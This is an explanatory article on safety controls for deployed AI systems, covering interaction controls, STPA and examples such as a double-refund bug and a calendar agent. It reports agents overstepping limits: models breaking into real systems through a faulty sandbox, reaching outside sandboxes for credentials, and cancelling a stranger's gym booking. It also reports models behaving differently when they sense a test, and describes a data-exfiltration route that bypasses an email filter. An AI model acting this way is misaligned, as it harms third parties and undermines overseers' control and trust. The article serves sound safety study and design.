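# Safety controls on the interactions within a deployed AI system

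## What a deployed AI system is made of, and why safe parts can combine unsafely

A *deployed system* is one or more AI models together with the software, data, equipment and people around them, and the rules those people follow. Software feeds a model text and acts on its output, databases supply it with facts, staff watch over it, and customers or patients are affected by the results. Engineers can make each part safer, but some accidents start in the channels between the parts while every part works as its makers intended, so engineers can also put controls on those channels.

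### One deployment, part by part

An online shop might use an AI agent for customer service. An *AI agent* is a model that works in a loop: it plans a step, acts through other software, observes the result and plans again. This one can look up orders and issue refunds. The program that runs the loop is the *harness*. It passes customers' messages to the model and sends the model's *tool calls*, which are requests to read data or carry out an action, to other software. The system's data are the shop's order records and written refund policy. Staff take over difficult conversations and approve large refunds. Customers can type whatever they like. The system also relies on two outside services, a courier that reports where parcels are and a payment company that moves the money, and the shop cannot change the software of either.

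A *link* is any channel through which one part of the system affects another. The customer's message, the tool call, the courier's tracking feed and a supervisor's click on "approve" are all links. Some links are easy to miss. If a staff member corrects an order record by hand and the model later reads it, the record is a link from that person to the model, even though nobody designed it as one.

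Now suppose the payment company is slow one afternoon. The harness sends a refund instruction, gets no reply within ten seconds and sends it again, because its programmers wanted it to cope with dropped connections. The payment company treats the two instructions as separate refunds and pays both. The model made one request, which was correct under the shop's policy. The harness retried as designed, and the payment company carried out each valid instruction it received. No part malfunctioned, but the shop will keep losing money this way whenever the payment company is slow to reply.

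Engineers would look here for the *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) narrows the term to states the system should never be in. Every plane in the air could crash, but planes have to fly, so the useful hazard for air traffic control is two planes closer together than the minimum separation. By the same reasoning, the shop's hazard is two live payment instructions for one refund, not the agent's ability to issue refunds, since that is its purpose. Harm follows if the money goes out before anyone notices. A *safety constraint* is a rule the system must satisfy to stay out of a hazard, in this case at most one live instruction per refund.

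An *interaction control* is a measure that limits, checks, delays, records or reverses what passes over a link. The link between the harness and the payment company could have several:

- A technical control, which software or hardware enforces: the harness refuses to send a second instruction until it has queried the payment company and found that the first did not go through.
- A procedural control, a rule that people follow: an accounts clerk compares each day's refunds with the orders before releasing the money.
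- An organisational control, which assigns duties, authority and resources: the shop makes one manager answerable for the link, lets that manager shut it without asking anyone, and pays for the clerk's hours.

A *model-level safeguard*, by contrast, changes or tests the model itself. The developer might train the model to refuse refunds that the policy rules out, or measure before release how easily a customer can persuade it to grant one. Both are worth doing, but neither would have prevented the double payment, because the retry happened in the harness after the model had finished running.

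### Safety is a property of the whole

System safety, the branch of engineering that studies such cases, developed in American aerospace in the 1950s through work on military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its central claim is that safety is an *emergent property*, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact with each other and with their surroundings, so engineers cannot determine it by examining any part alone.

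Leveson uses a valve to show that a part's safety depends on the system around it. An engineer can measure how dependably a valve opens on a bench, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing which plant it will go into and what the rest of the plant does. The same is true of an automatic door. In any setting, it must not close on a person. In a building, it should also open whenever someone asks, since there may be a fire, but on a moving train, opening on request could kill passengers.

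When engineers call a property "emergent", they are making a claim about how to study it, not saying that it can't be explained. Leveson grants that one could eventually explain the shape of an apple from its cells. Engineers usually study a complicated thing by taking it apart, which works when each part behaves the same alone as it does with the others and when the interactions are simple enough to add back afterwards. In her view, systems full of software, feedback loops and people meet neither condition.

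Much engineering effort goes into *reliability*, which Leveson defines as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. People confuse the two because they often occur together, but increasing one can reduce the other. For example, thicker walls make a pressure tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it does so at a higher pressure and causes more damage.

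### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's best-known example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the project, appointed a review board and published its findings in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* says the software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of contact, or the lander might tip over. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface, while the lander was still on its parachute. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings, and in ground tests most of the false signals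 lasted that long. According to the JPL board, the software then kept the false signal in memory. When it began to act on touchdown data at 40 metres, it used the stored signal and shut the engines down. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second at that point and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

This account is a reconstruction, because the spacecraft sent no data during the descent. The JPL board had "little doubt" about the probable cause but could not rule out six other plausible ones.

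Sources also disagree about what the example shows. According to Leveson, the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified, but the designers had failed to account for the interaction between them. The JPL board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented", since its makers had meant it to ignore early signals. That sounds like an ordinary defective part. Leveson's paper on spacecraft accidents mostly reconciles the two accounts. The flight software was under a general requirement to guard against premature touchdown signals, but the software requirements did not specifically describe the signals produced by leg deployment, so the programmers made no provision for them. The software therefore met its detailed requirements but not the general one, and the popular version of the story, in which no part was at fault, is slightly oversimplified.

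The case still shows why checking each part separately is not enough. An engineer who examined only the legs would have seen a normal, expected flicker in a sensor. A programmer who checked the code against its detailed requirements would have found that it complied. Before the landing, even a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts, who had listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways the mission could fail, dropped the concern after reading the contractor's description of the software and its tests. The test of the touchdown system could not show how the software would respond to a false signal when the legs deployed.

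Backup parts do not prevent this kind of accident, because they protect against parts that wear out at random. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4 and included a function that the new rocket did not need. When that function received an unexpected value, the main guidance computer shut itself down, and so did the backup, which was processing the same value. Nothing had worn out, and as Leveson notes, both computers did exactly what their designers had told them to do.

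The argument also applies to systems without computers. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who normally checked them had returned to the wheelhouse to keep to the schedule. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show their position, so the system lacked a link from the doors to the captain. Leveson uses the case to argue that reliable organisations are not necessarily safe, because the people responsible for ship design, harbour design, scheduling and operation each made reasonable decisions on the information they had, without knowing how those decisions would combine.

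A system can also be safe when some of its parts are unreliable. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software products, advises engineers to treat every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and to design the system to handle its mistakes. It recommends ways to undo an action, limits outside the model, an independent check that catches mistakes, and isolation that stops a fault in one part from spreading. Builders of AI systems therefore do not have to wait for a model that never makes mistakes, which may be the most useful consequence of the distinction between safety and reliability.

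### How the idea came to AI

Roel Dobbe, who works on AI and public policy at Delft University of Technology, applied seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He defined AI as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. One of his cases is software that predicts where crime will occur. Its developers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a test for bias. Police officers then use the predictions at their own discretion and make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily. Those arrests become training data for the next version of the model. Bias returns through the links between the model, officers and records, and changing the model alone will not keep it out.

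Others have since built on the same foundation. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed that evaluators examine three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and what follows for society. A test can show that a model produces false statements, but whether they deceive anyone depends on who reads them, in what application, and with what labels. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, class scores on safety and fairness benchmarks as properties of a component, necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. They also answer the objection that a large general-purpose model leaves fewer parts to interact, arguing that such a model combines many components, inputs and human choices, which still interact inside it. The idea has reached official research agendas.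 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a heading for "system safety assessment", separate from the one for evaluating systems.

The vocabulary for deployed AI systems is not settled, and the choice of definition can affect which safety measures people consider. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, found no entry for "AI system" in the glossary of the International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. The nearest entry, "system", describes "an integrated setup that combines one or more AI models with other components", with user interfaces and content filters as the examples. It mentions users only as the people who will interact with the finished application, and it omits staff, procedures and institutions. Dobbe objects that this describes the technical subsystem of something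 larger, and that anyone who starts from it will overlook human factors, working protocols, bans and training requirements as ways to prevent harm. He also objects that the glossary's definition of safety centres on avoiding harmful outputs, though he allows that its mention of costly malfunctions leaves room for a broader definition.

Dobbe's criticism of the glossary is fair, but it is weaker when applied to the whole report. As he points out, the report elsewhere describes system safety as covering organisational structures and human factors, and recommends it. The experts did not carry this wider idea into their definitions or executive summary. Dobbe was criticising the 2025 edition, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) have since published *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Weidinger and colleagues also use the term narrowly. They argue for the wide view, but their own paper uses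 "AI system" for a trained model that may include filters.

### Where the system ends

Where the boundary of a "system" is drawn determines which controls people will consider. Leveson acknowledges that no boundary is the true one, and advises drawing it to include the conditions behind an accident over which the designers have some control. The designers of a chemical plant cannot control the wind or where people choose to live, so for them the hazard is an uncontrolled release of chemicals. A local government can control where people live, through zoning, and can prepare an evacuation. If it joins the analysis, the boundary widens to include those measures.

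The shop's double refund shows how much turns on this. Each row below keeps the controls of the rows above it and adds more.

| Boundary drawn around | Controls that become available against the double refund |
|---|---|
| The model | None, since the model made one correct request |
| The model and the shop's software | The harness queries the first payment before it sends a second instruction |
| The whole shop, staff included | The clerk compares refunds with orders; a manager has authority to shut the link |
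| The shop and the payment company | Each refund carries a unique number, and the payment company rejects repeats |

Drawing the system boundary more widely can also make safety easier to achieve. In Leveson's example of a spacecraft launch, changing the launch procedure may control a hazard that would otherwise require serious compromises in the spacecraft's design. A team that can change only the spacecraft will miss that option. So will a developer who tries to train a danger out of a model when a limit on refunds would contain it. This holds whether or not a model can be safe or unsafe by itself, which is disputed.

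A definition of an AI system can be too broad to help in choosing controls. Kroll and colleagues include "political-economic forces" in theirs, and they may be right that such forces help to cause accidents, but a shop manager cannot control them. Leveson's test of what somebody in the analysis can actually change is a better guide for choosing controls, and STPA, the hazard-finding method she developed, has to begin there. The test needs care when a company assembles its system from existing products, as most companies that deploy AI do. Each product may have been safe in the system it was designed for, but Leveson warns that the constraints built into each may not cover the hazards of the combination. In the example, the payment company had no reason to expect a customer's software to resend messages, and the shop's programmers had no reason to think that resending an unanswered message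 could cost money.

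## How controls on interactions differ from safeguards inside the model

The shop in the double-refund example can change its own software today, and it can ask the payment company to reject repeated instructions. It probably can't change the model, because most shops would rent one from a *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The shop is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. A provider trains one model for thousands of deployers and can't know what each will connect it to, while a deployer knows or can find out, but can change little about the model.

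McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the provider's work "upstream" safety. They use "downstream" for the older engineering practice of assessing a system where people will use it. Their example is a humanoid robot. As with Leveson's automatic door, the right controls depend on the setting, such as a limit on the robot's force in a care home or a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance work in a factory.

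Model-level safeguards and interaction controls differ on several other points.

| | Model-level safeguard | Interaction control |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or its behaviour in tests | Messages, tool calls, payments and approvals on their way from one part to another |
| Information about context | What training supplied, plus whatever the user and the harness put in front of the model | Any record its builder connects, such as orders, identities or earlier refunds |
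| Who can install or change it | Usually the provider | Whoever runs one end of the link: the deployer, the provider or an outside service |
| Guarantee or probability | A probability, which testers estimate | A guarantee for exact rules in software; a probability for filters and human checks |
| When a new model arrives | The provider must train and test again | It stays in place but may need new settings |
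| How it fails | Unfamiliar or hostile input; behaviour in use that differs from behaviour in tests | A route around it, a wrong rule, a faulty set-up, or too many blocks on legitimate work |

Providers install interaction controls too. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes one underlying model in two forms. The general public gets Fable, which has *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories. When a classifier detects a request on a risky subject, a weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests. Vetted organisations can get Mythos, which has some of those safeguards removed.

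Anthropic has since replaced the model twice, and its classifiers show that a control outside the model can stay in place when the model changes but needs continued adjustment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, the company kept the biology safeguards from the earlier release. Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic left a wider safety margin for hacking requests and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic called equally robust.

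### Whether safety can belong to a model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to look at a document. The email's text is harmless because the malicious content is all in the document, which the attacker never shows the model. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, including legitimate marketing emails.

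Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that an attacker chooses how much context to give the model, so the model lacks the information to decide correctly, however well the developer has trained it. They think developers might fix *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to break its training, but a model that followed its training perfectly would still write the phishing email. They want defences where attackers use what models produce. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which people have had a couple of decades to improve.

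Their argument is narrower than their title suggests. The essay is mostly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also make exceptions for child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally made an exception for sexual images of people who had not consented, but removed it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone consented. They still think developers should make models refuse all nudes, because refusing harmless requests for nudes does little harm, while refusing harmless requests for emails would do a lot. This is a significant concession, because it implies that a model that lacks context may still be the right place for a safeguard when mistaken refusals do little harm.

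In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the system or its surroundings. He thought they had made several important points but objected to any blanket statement that excludes either level.

Much of this dispute is about the word "property". Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can judge a model safe without knowing where it will run, while O'Keefe asks where an intervention would do the most good. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that nobody can certify a model as safe in the abstract, and O'Keefe could still be right that training it to refuse certain requests is the best measure available. Leveson's view of safety as a property of the whole system supports Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the word, but O'Keefe's question is more useful to someone choosing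 controls.

### Dangerous text and a wrongful payment

If someone asks a model how to make a weapon and gets an accurate answer, the text goes straight to that person's screen and nobody can recall it. The deployed system has no later step where anyone could stop the harm, so a model that refuses is very valuable.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered this in 2024 by pointing out that the information was already on the internet, that the hard parts were obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, and that most of an attacker's questions would look like ordinary biology. The first point has since become weaker. Anthropic judged in its September 2026 system card that its model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Checks are still possible at the later steps, since companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders,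 but an AI provider does not run those companies.

Controls can also apply to the link between the user and the model. Fable's classifiers are one example. A provider can also restrict what users can send and receive so that there is little opportunity for dangerous use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a fixed type of result, such as a list of suggested patches. The customer cannot type a request for attack code. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer a model directly. Some risk remains, because a detailed report of a flaw could help an attacker as well as a defender.

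Providers lose these options when they publish a model's weights. People who run the model on their own computers can leave out every control the developer would have put around it. Only the safeguards inside the model remain, and a determined user can remove those by retraining the model.

A wrongful payment is different because the money has to pass through the shop's software. Suppose a customer persuades the shop's agent to approve a refund larger than the order. A gate in front of the payment company can look up the order and reject any refund that exceeds the price paid, goes to a different card or repeats an earlier refund. The customer's persuasion doesn't affect the gate, because the gate never reads the conversation. Even if the model were very easy to manipulate, its refunds could not cost the shop more than the price of its genuine orders.

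The gate can't detect whether a customer who reports a broken vase is lying. The shop has to rely on the model's judgement, a clerk, or a decision about how much money it can afford to lose to false claims. Better model training would save the shop money even in this case, where an interaction control works unusually well.

The two cases suggest that a model-level safeguard works best when the output alone reveals the harm and won't pass through a guarded link afterward. A gate is most useful when the output looks innocent but better information is available at the next link, as with refunds and, to some extent, phishing.

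Misuse is hardest to stop when the content is innocent and no control covers the interactions involved. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a propagandist who asks for accurate summaries of news stories and adds the misleading context separately. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. Neither a refusal by the model nor a gate on its interactions helps much in such cases, but a provider that hosts the model can still search its records afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests from an account to judge by, while the model has to respond to each one as it comes.

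### Capability added after training

A test before release covers the model as the tester was able to use it, and later users may get more out of it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the difference "non-model gains" and divide it into three kinds:

- *Inference gain* comes from spending more computing power on each question. With one such technique, a small model with about four billion weights performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
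- *Systems gain* comes from tools and surrounding software. Google DeepMind built Big Sleep by giving a model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a security flaw that nobody had known about.
- *Asset gain* comes from things the developer never had, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

As a result, model-level rules, which rest on tests before release, cover less and less of what deployed systems can do. Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, would keep those rules and add others to govern the systems that people build on models, the organisations behind them, and how people delegate work to agents. They would also have cloud companies watch for misuse, though they concede that this faces serious legal and technical obstacles.

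One objection to relying on controls on interactions is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. The most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, ran on models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models might be enough. One reply is that the most capable systems may still require the best models, while many more people reach a level of capability that is already dangerous. That seems right for hacking, where others can freely use the method for building a good system once somebody has published it.

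It is less relevant to the shop. Goemans and colleagues say that most systems built on frontier models don't extend what AI can do in any important way, and a refund tool certainly doesn't. But a deployer can create a hazard without adding any dangerous capability. A slow reply and a program that tried again were enough to cause the double refund.

### Rules that do not match what the system can do

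Interaction controls have a similar weakness, since someone may add a tool and forget to add a rule for it. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works at the software company Mashin, compares what a system can do with what its rules cover. An action the system can perform is under control if a rule covers it and a risk if no rule does. McCann calls a rule about an action the system can't perform "theater", because it can make people feel protected while preventing nothing.

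In one example, an agent can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive information, including credit card numbers that the agent cannot access. The agent retrieves sensitive data from the database, puts it into a web address and sends it out through the browser, which the filter does not monitor.

McCann solves this by making the two boundaries coincide by design. The agent's own code can only submit requests in a fixed format, and a single gate carries out or refuses each one. Operating systems already handle an ordinary program's request to open a file this way. Because every action must go through the gate, nobody can add a tool that bypasses it.

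He supports this with Rice's theorem, a 1953 mathematical result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no checker can always determine correctly whether the code an agent writes will obey the rules. McCann's gate avoids this problem because it examines only the current request.

The theorem restricts designers less than McCann's subtitle, "Why Behavioral AI Governance Fails Structurally", implies. A checker can still correctly judge the particular programs an organization runs, or reject any program it can't verify. McCann accepts that several imperfect checks together can be safe enough for many deployments.

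His guarantee also has limits. He says that the gate will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. His example suggests another limit, since confirming that the agent has permission to use the browser doesn't settle whether a particular web address contains a customer's secret. To block the leak, the system would also need something like information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy and stops it from going where the labels forbid. Similarly, software can guarantee that no refund exceeds the price of the order, but not that every customer who receives one told the truth.

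Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a missing rule in a case reported by ABC News. An Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking service did not check that the person cancelling a reservation was the one who held it. The agent tested this by removing the first person on the waiting list, which moved the man up to third. He immediately told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. Only the booking service's operators could have added the missing check. But a better model would have left a stranger's booking alone, and Lu and Bengio class the case as a failure of both the model and the service.

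They sort this and several other incidents from 2026 into ten kinds of failure, and place five mainly in the surrounding system, two mainly in the model and three in both. The incidents are too few and too unusual to show how often each kind occurs.

### When an outer control fails

Some of those incidents began with a faulty *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while being tested on hacking. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model online. Anthropic discovered the cases only by searching old transcripts, and its first search missed one of the four.

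Once the sandbox had failed, what happened next depended heavily on the model. Lu and Bengio report that an older Claude model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one in another incident reached the same conclusion and stopped. Two runs can't establish that newer models behave better, but Anthropic has since tested this on a larger scale. Pogorelec reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released in June. A deployer with an unnoticed hole in its sandbox would therefore be much better off with the newer model.

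Measures outside the model also help. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. (This is a different measure from the 3.1%.) Simple changes at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model or giving it a way to report weaknesses, made models reach outside up to 96% less often. These changes don't fit neatly into either column of the table because they alter what passes over the link to the model, not its weights, but work only if the model cooperates.

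All such results call for caution because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) cites the company's separate audits of model behaviour. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected something it chose to do. The figure for three other recent models was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The 3.1% figure is therefore not a safe estimate of the rate in ordinary use. By contrast, a rule that caps refunds at the price of the order works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

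### What two layers are worth together

Since both kinds of protection fail, a careful deployer will want both, and it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. Take some invented numbers. The shop's model wrongly approves a refund in 1% of cases, and a gate misses 5% of wrongful refunds. If the failures are independent, meaning that the gate does no worse on the model's mistakes than on other wrongful refunds, the shop pays a wrongful refund in

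0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05% of cases.

The general formula is

P(wrongful refund paid) = P(model errs) × P(gate misses | model errs),

where the bar means "given that". The last term is the one that causes trouble. The 5% probably came from a test in which somebody made up a batch of improper refunds and counted how many got past the gate. The wrongful refunds that reach the gate in real use have already fooled the model, so they are likely to be harder to spot. If the gate misses 60% of them, the result is 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, or 0.6%, which is twelve times worse.

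In 100,000 cases, that means 600 wrongful refunds instead of 50. The gate is still worth having, because without it there would be 1,000. But if the gate still missed 60% of errors, the provider would have to cut the model's error rate from 1% to about 0.08% to get back down to 50 by improving the model alone.

The shop might not notice the difference, because the gate's log lists only the 400 refunds it stopped. A manager who believes the 5% figure will calculate that the model made about 421 errors and that 21 got through, when 600 did. To estimate the real number, someone has to check a sample of the refunds the gate approved.

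A high miss rate of this kind is especially likely when the gate is a second AI model. If it is a copy of the first, it will probably accept a forged complaint that the first accepted. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, contrasts this with most institutions, where an important decision passes through several people and one may catch another's mistake. Copies of a model share its defects and so can fail together, which reliability engineers call a *common-mode failure*. Buying the second model from another company may help less than the shop hopes, since researchers have found that different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

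McDermid and colleagues also describe *common-cause failure*, in which one underlying problem, such as a flood, disables several parts at about the same time. In the shop, the problem might be a courier's feed that wrongly lists a parcel as lost. The model will approve the refund, and so will any gate that relies on the same feed, even if the gate is ten lines of ordinary code.

A gate therefore helps most when it works differently from the model and uses different records. A fixed rule that checks each refund against the payment company's own record of the sale meets both conditions. Its result does not depend on what the customer says or on the shop's order database, which may contain errors. A second model may be useful for questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether a complaint is plausible, but the shop should first measure how many of the first model's actual mistakes the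 second one catches.

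## Finding dangerous interactions and turning them into rules

The shop's gate rejects a refund larger than the order because somebody expected that a customer might ask for too much, but no control blocked the double payment, which nobody had foreseen. Engineers can look for such interactions in advance with *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method Leveson developed with John Thomas. They find hazards by examining who controls what in a system, and with what feedback. Several research groups have tried STPA on AI.

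### The steps of STPA

An analyst starts by naming the *losses* the system must avoid. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values. For example, the shop could lose money, or a customer could go without a refund the shop owes. The analyst then names the hazards that could cause these losses. One is the pair of live instructions that led to the double payment, and another is a refund the shop owes but has no live instruction to pay.

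The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback returns. A *controller* can be a person, a team or a program. At the shop, the manager sets the refund policy, the agent orders refunds through the harness, and the harness sends instructions to the payment company. Feedback comes from the payment company's replies and the clerk's daily comparison. Each controller also has a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls. The harness's model is very simple. It treats a refund as either paid or not received, and it counts ten seconds without a reply as "not received".

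The analyst then asks how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. There are four kinds of *unsafe control action*, shown here for the harness's instruction to pay a refund.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The harness never sends the instruction, and the customer goes unpaid |
| Given wrongly | The harness sends a second instruction while the first is still live |
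| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The harness sends the instruction before a supervisor has approved a large refund |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable to a single payment, but a manager who suspends all refunds might lift the suspension before engineers have fixed the fault |

The analyst then looks for causes. The harness sends the second instruction because the reply is late and its process model has no state for "accepted but slow". From this, the analyst can write a safety constraint that the harness must check on the first payment before repeating it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) also includes constraints for a system that is already in a hazard. For the shop, such a constraint might be that the harness must cancel one instruction and alert the manager if two are live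 for the same refund.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They worked from public documents and described a typical company. One of their unsafe control actions is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done the damage. The warning may have sat in a queue, or the company's approval procedure may have taken too long. An engineer who tested only the shutdown command would miss these delays.

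### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traces one hazard from the loss it could cause to a rule that software could enforce. The example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and discloses the medical appointment. There is no attacker, the tools all work, and moving the meeting is sensible.

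A developer could have a second model check outgoing emails for sensitive content. Doshi and colleagues object that someone would have to anticipate the problem first, and that the checker might still miss a private detail or block a harmless email.

They use a shortened form of STPA instead. They list the stakeholders, ask what each one values, turn each value into a loss, and look for behaviour that could cause it. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The people invited to the meeting value timely news, so another is a delay in hearing about the change. This leads to two requirements:

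- Notification emails contain only the essential details of the event (time, location, title and description). They leave out private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly tells everyone else who is attending.

Both are needed, since an agent that never emailed anyone would satisfy the first perfectly. But software can't check either one as written, because it has no definition of "private" or "promptly". Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite them as a data-flow rule and an ordering rule:

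- The details of an event are private to anyone who is not attending it, and information derived from them is at least as private. Every email must exclude whatever is private to its recipient.
- Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

The first rewrite removes a difficult judgement. A model has to judge from an appointment's title whether it is embarrassing, and can get that wrong, but the guest list shows whether Bob is attending. The drawback is that the rule protects a haircut as strictly as a hospital visit, which is why users can change the privacy labels.

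There are four ways to enforce the rules, all outside the agent so that it can't ignore them.

| Enforcement | Use in the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Private data may not flow into an email |
| Require | One email must go to each attendee after a change |
| Allow | The first email to each attendee after a change needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
| Ask the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

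Deciding how much to block is hard. Once a model has read the whole calendar, anything it writes might draw on the medical appointment. The most cautious policy Doshi and colleagues suggest forbids emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so this policy could also block the emails that the ordering rule requires. Hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email seems more practical. A developer willing to accept some risk could instead allow emails that use an approved template.

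"Require" is difficult for a different reason. A program that checks tool calls can refuse a call but can't make a model produce one. It could instead refuse all other calls until the emails have gone out, or send a standard email itself.

Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model included the tools, the steps an agent could take and the messages between them, with labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. Alloy's analyser tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email, but it found none once the rules and confirmation steps were added. The agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

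This is good evidence that the rules work together, but only for sequences within the length limit. It also depends on all the data having correct labels and on real software enforcing the rules exactly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built that software, but they planned a policy engine that would intercept an agent's tool calls.

### How many requirements can become rules

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers later examined how often code can enforce written requirements for customer-service agents, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements that concerned the agent's behaviour. Only five of those 93 needed data-flow or ordering rules, so the calendar agent is harder than most. The rest needed only simple measures,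 such as checking that a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it.

The medical figures deserve less weight. The original test had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models write one, and that policy may differ from what a hospital would ask for.

The requirements that code could not enforce mostly concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation or common sense. One barred an airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code could enforce, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who wrote "I want my money back" would get no compensation, so the airline would have to decide whether reliable enforcement justified refusing such requests.

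Language models can also help translate written policies into formal rules. Mondl and Maisel (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had one model draft the rules and another criticise them. The resulting rules covered substantially more of the medical assistant's policy than earlier hand-written ones. But better translation doesn't help if the written policy omits a hazard, so someone still has to do the analysis first.

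### Comparison with methods that look for failures

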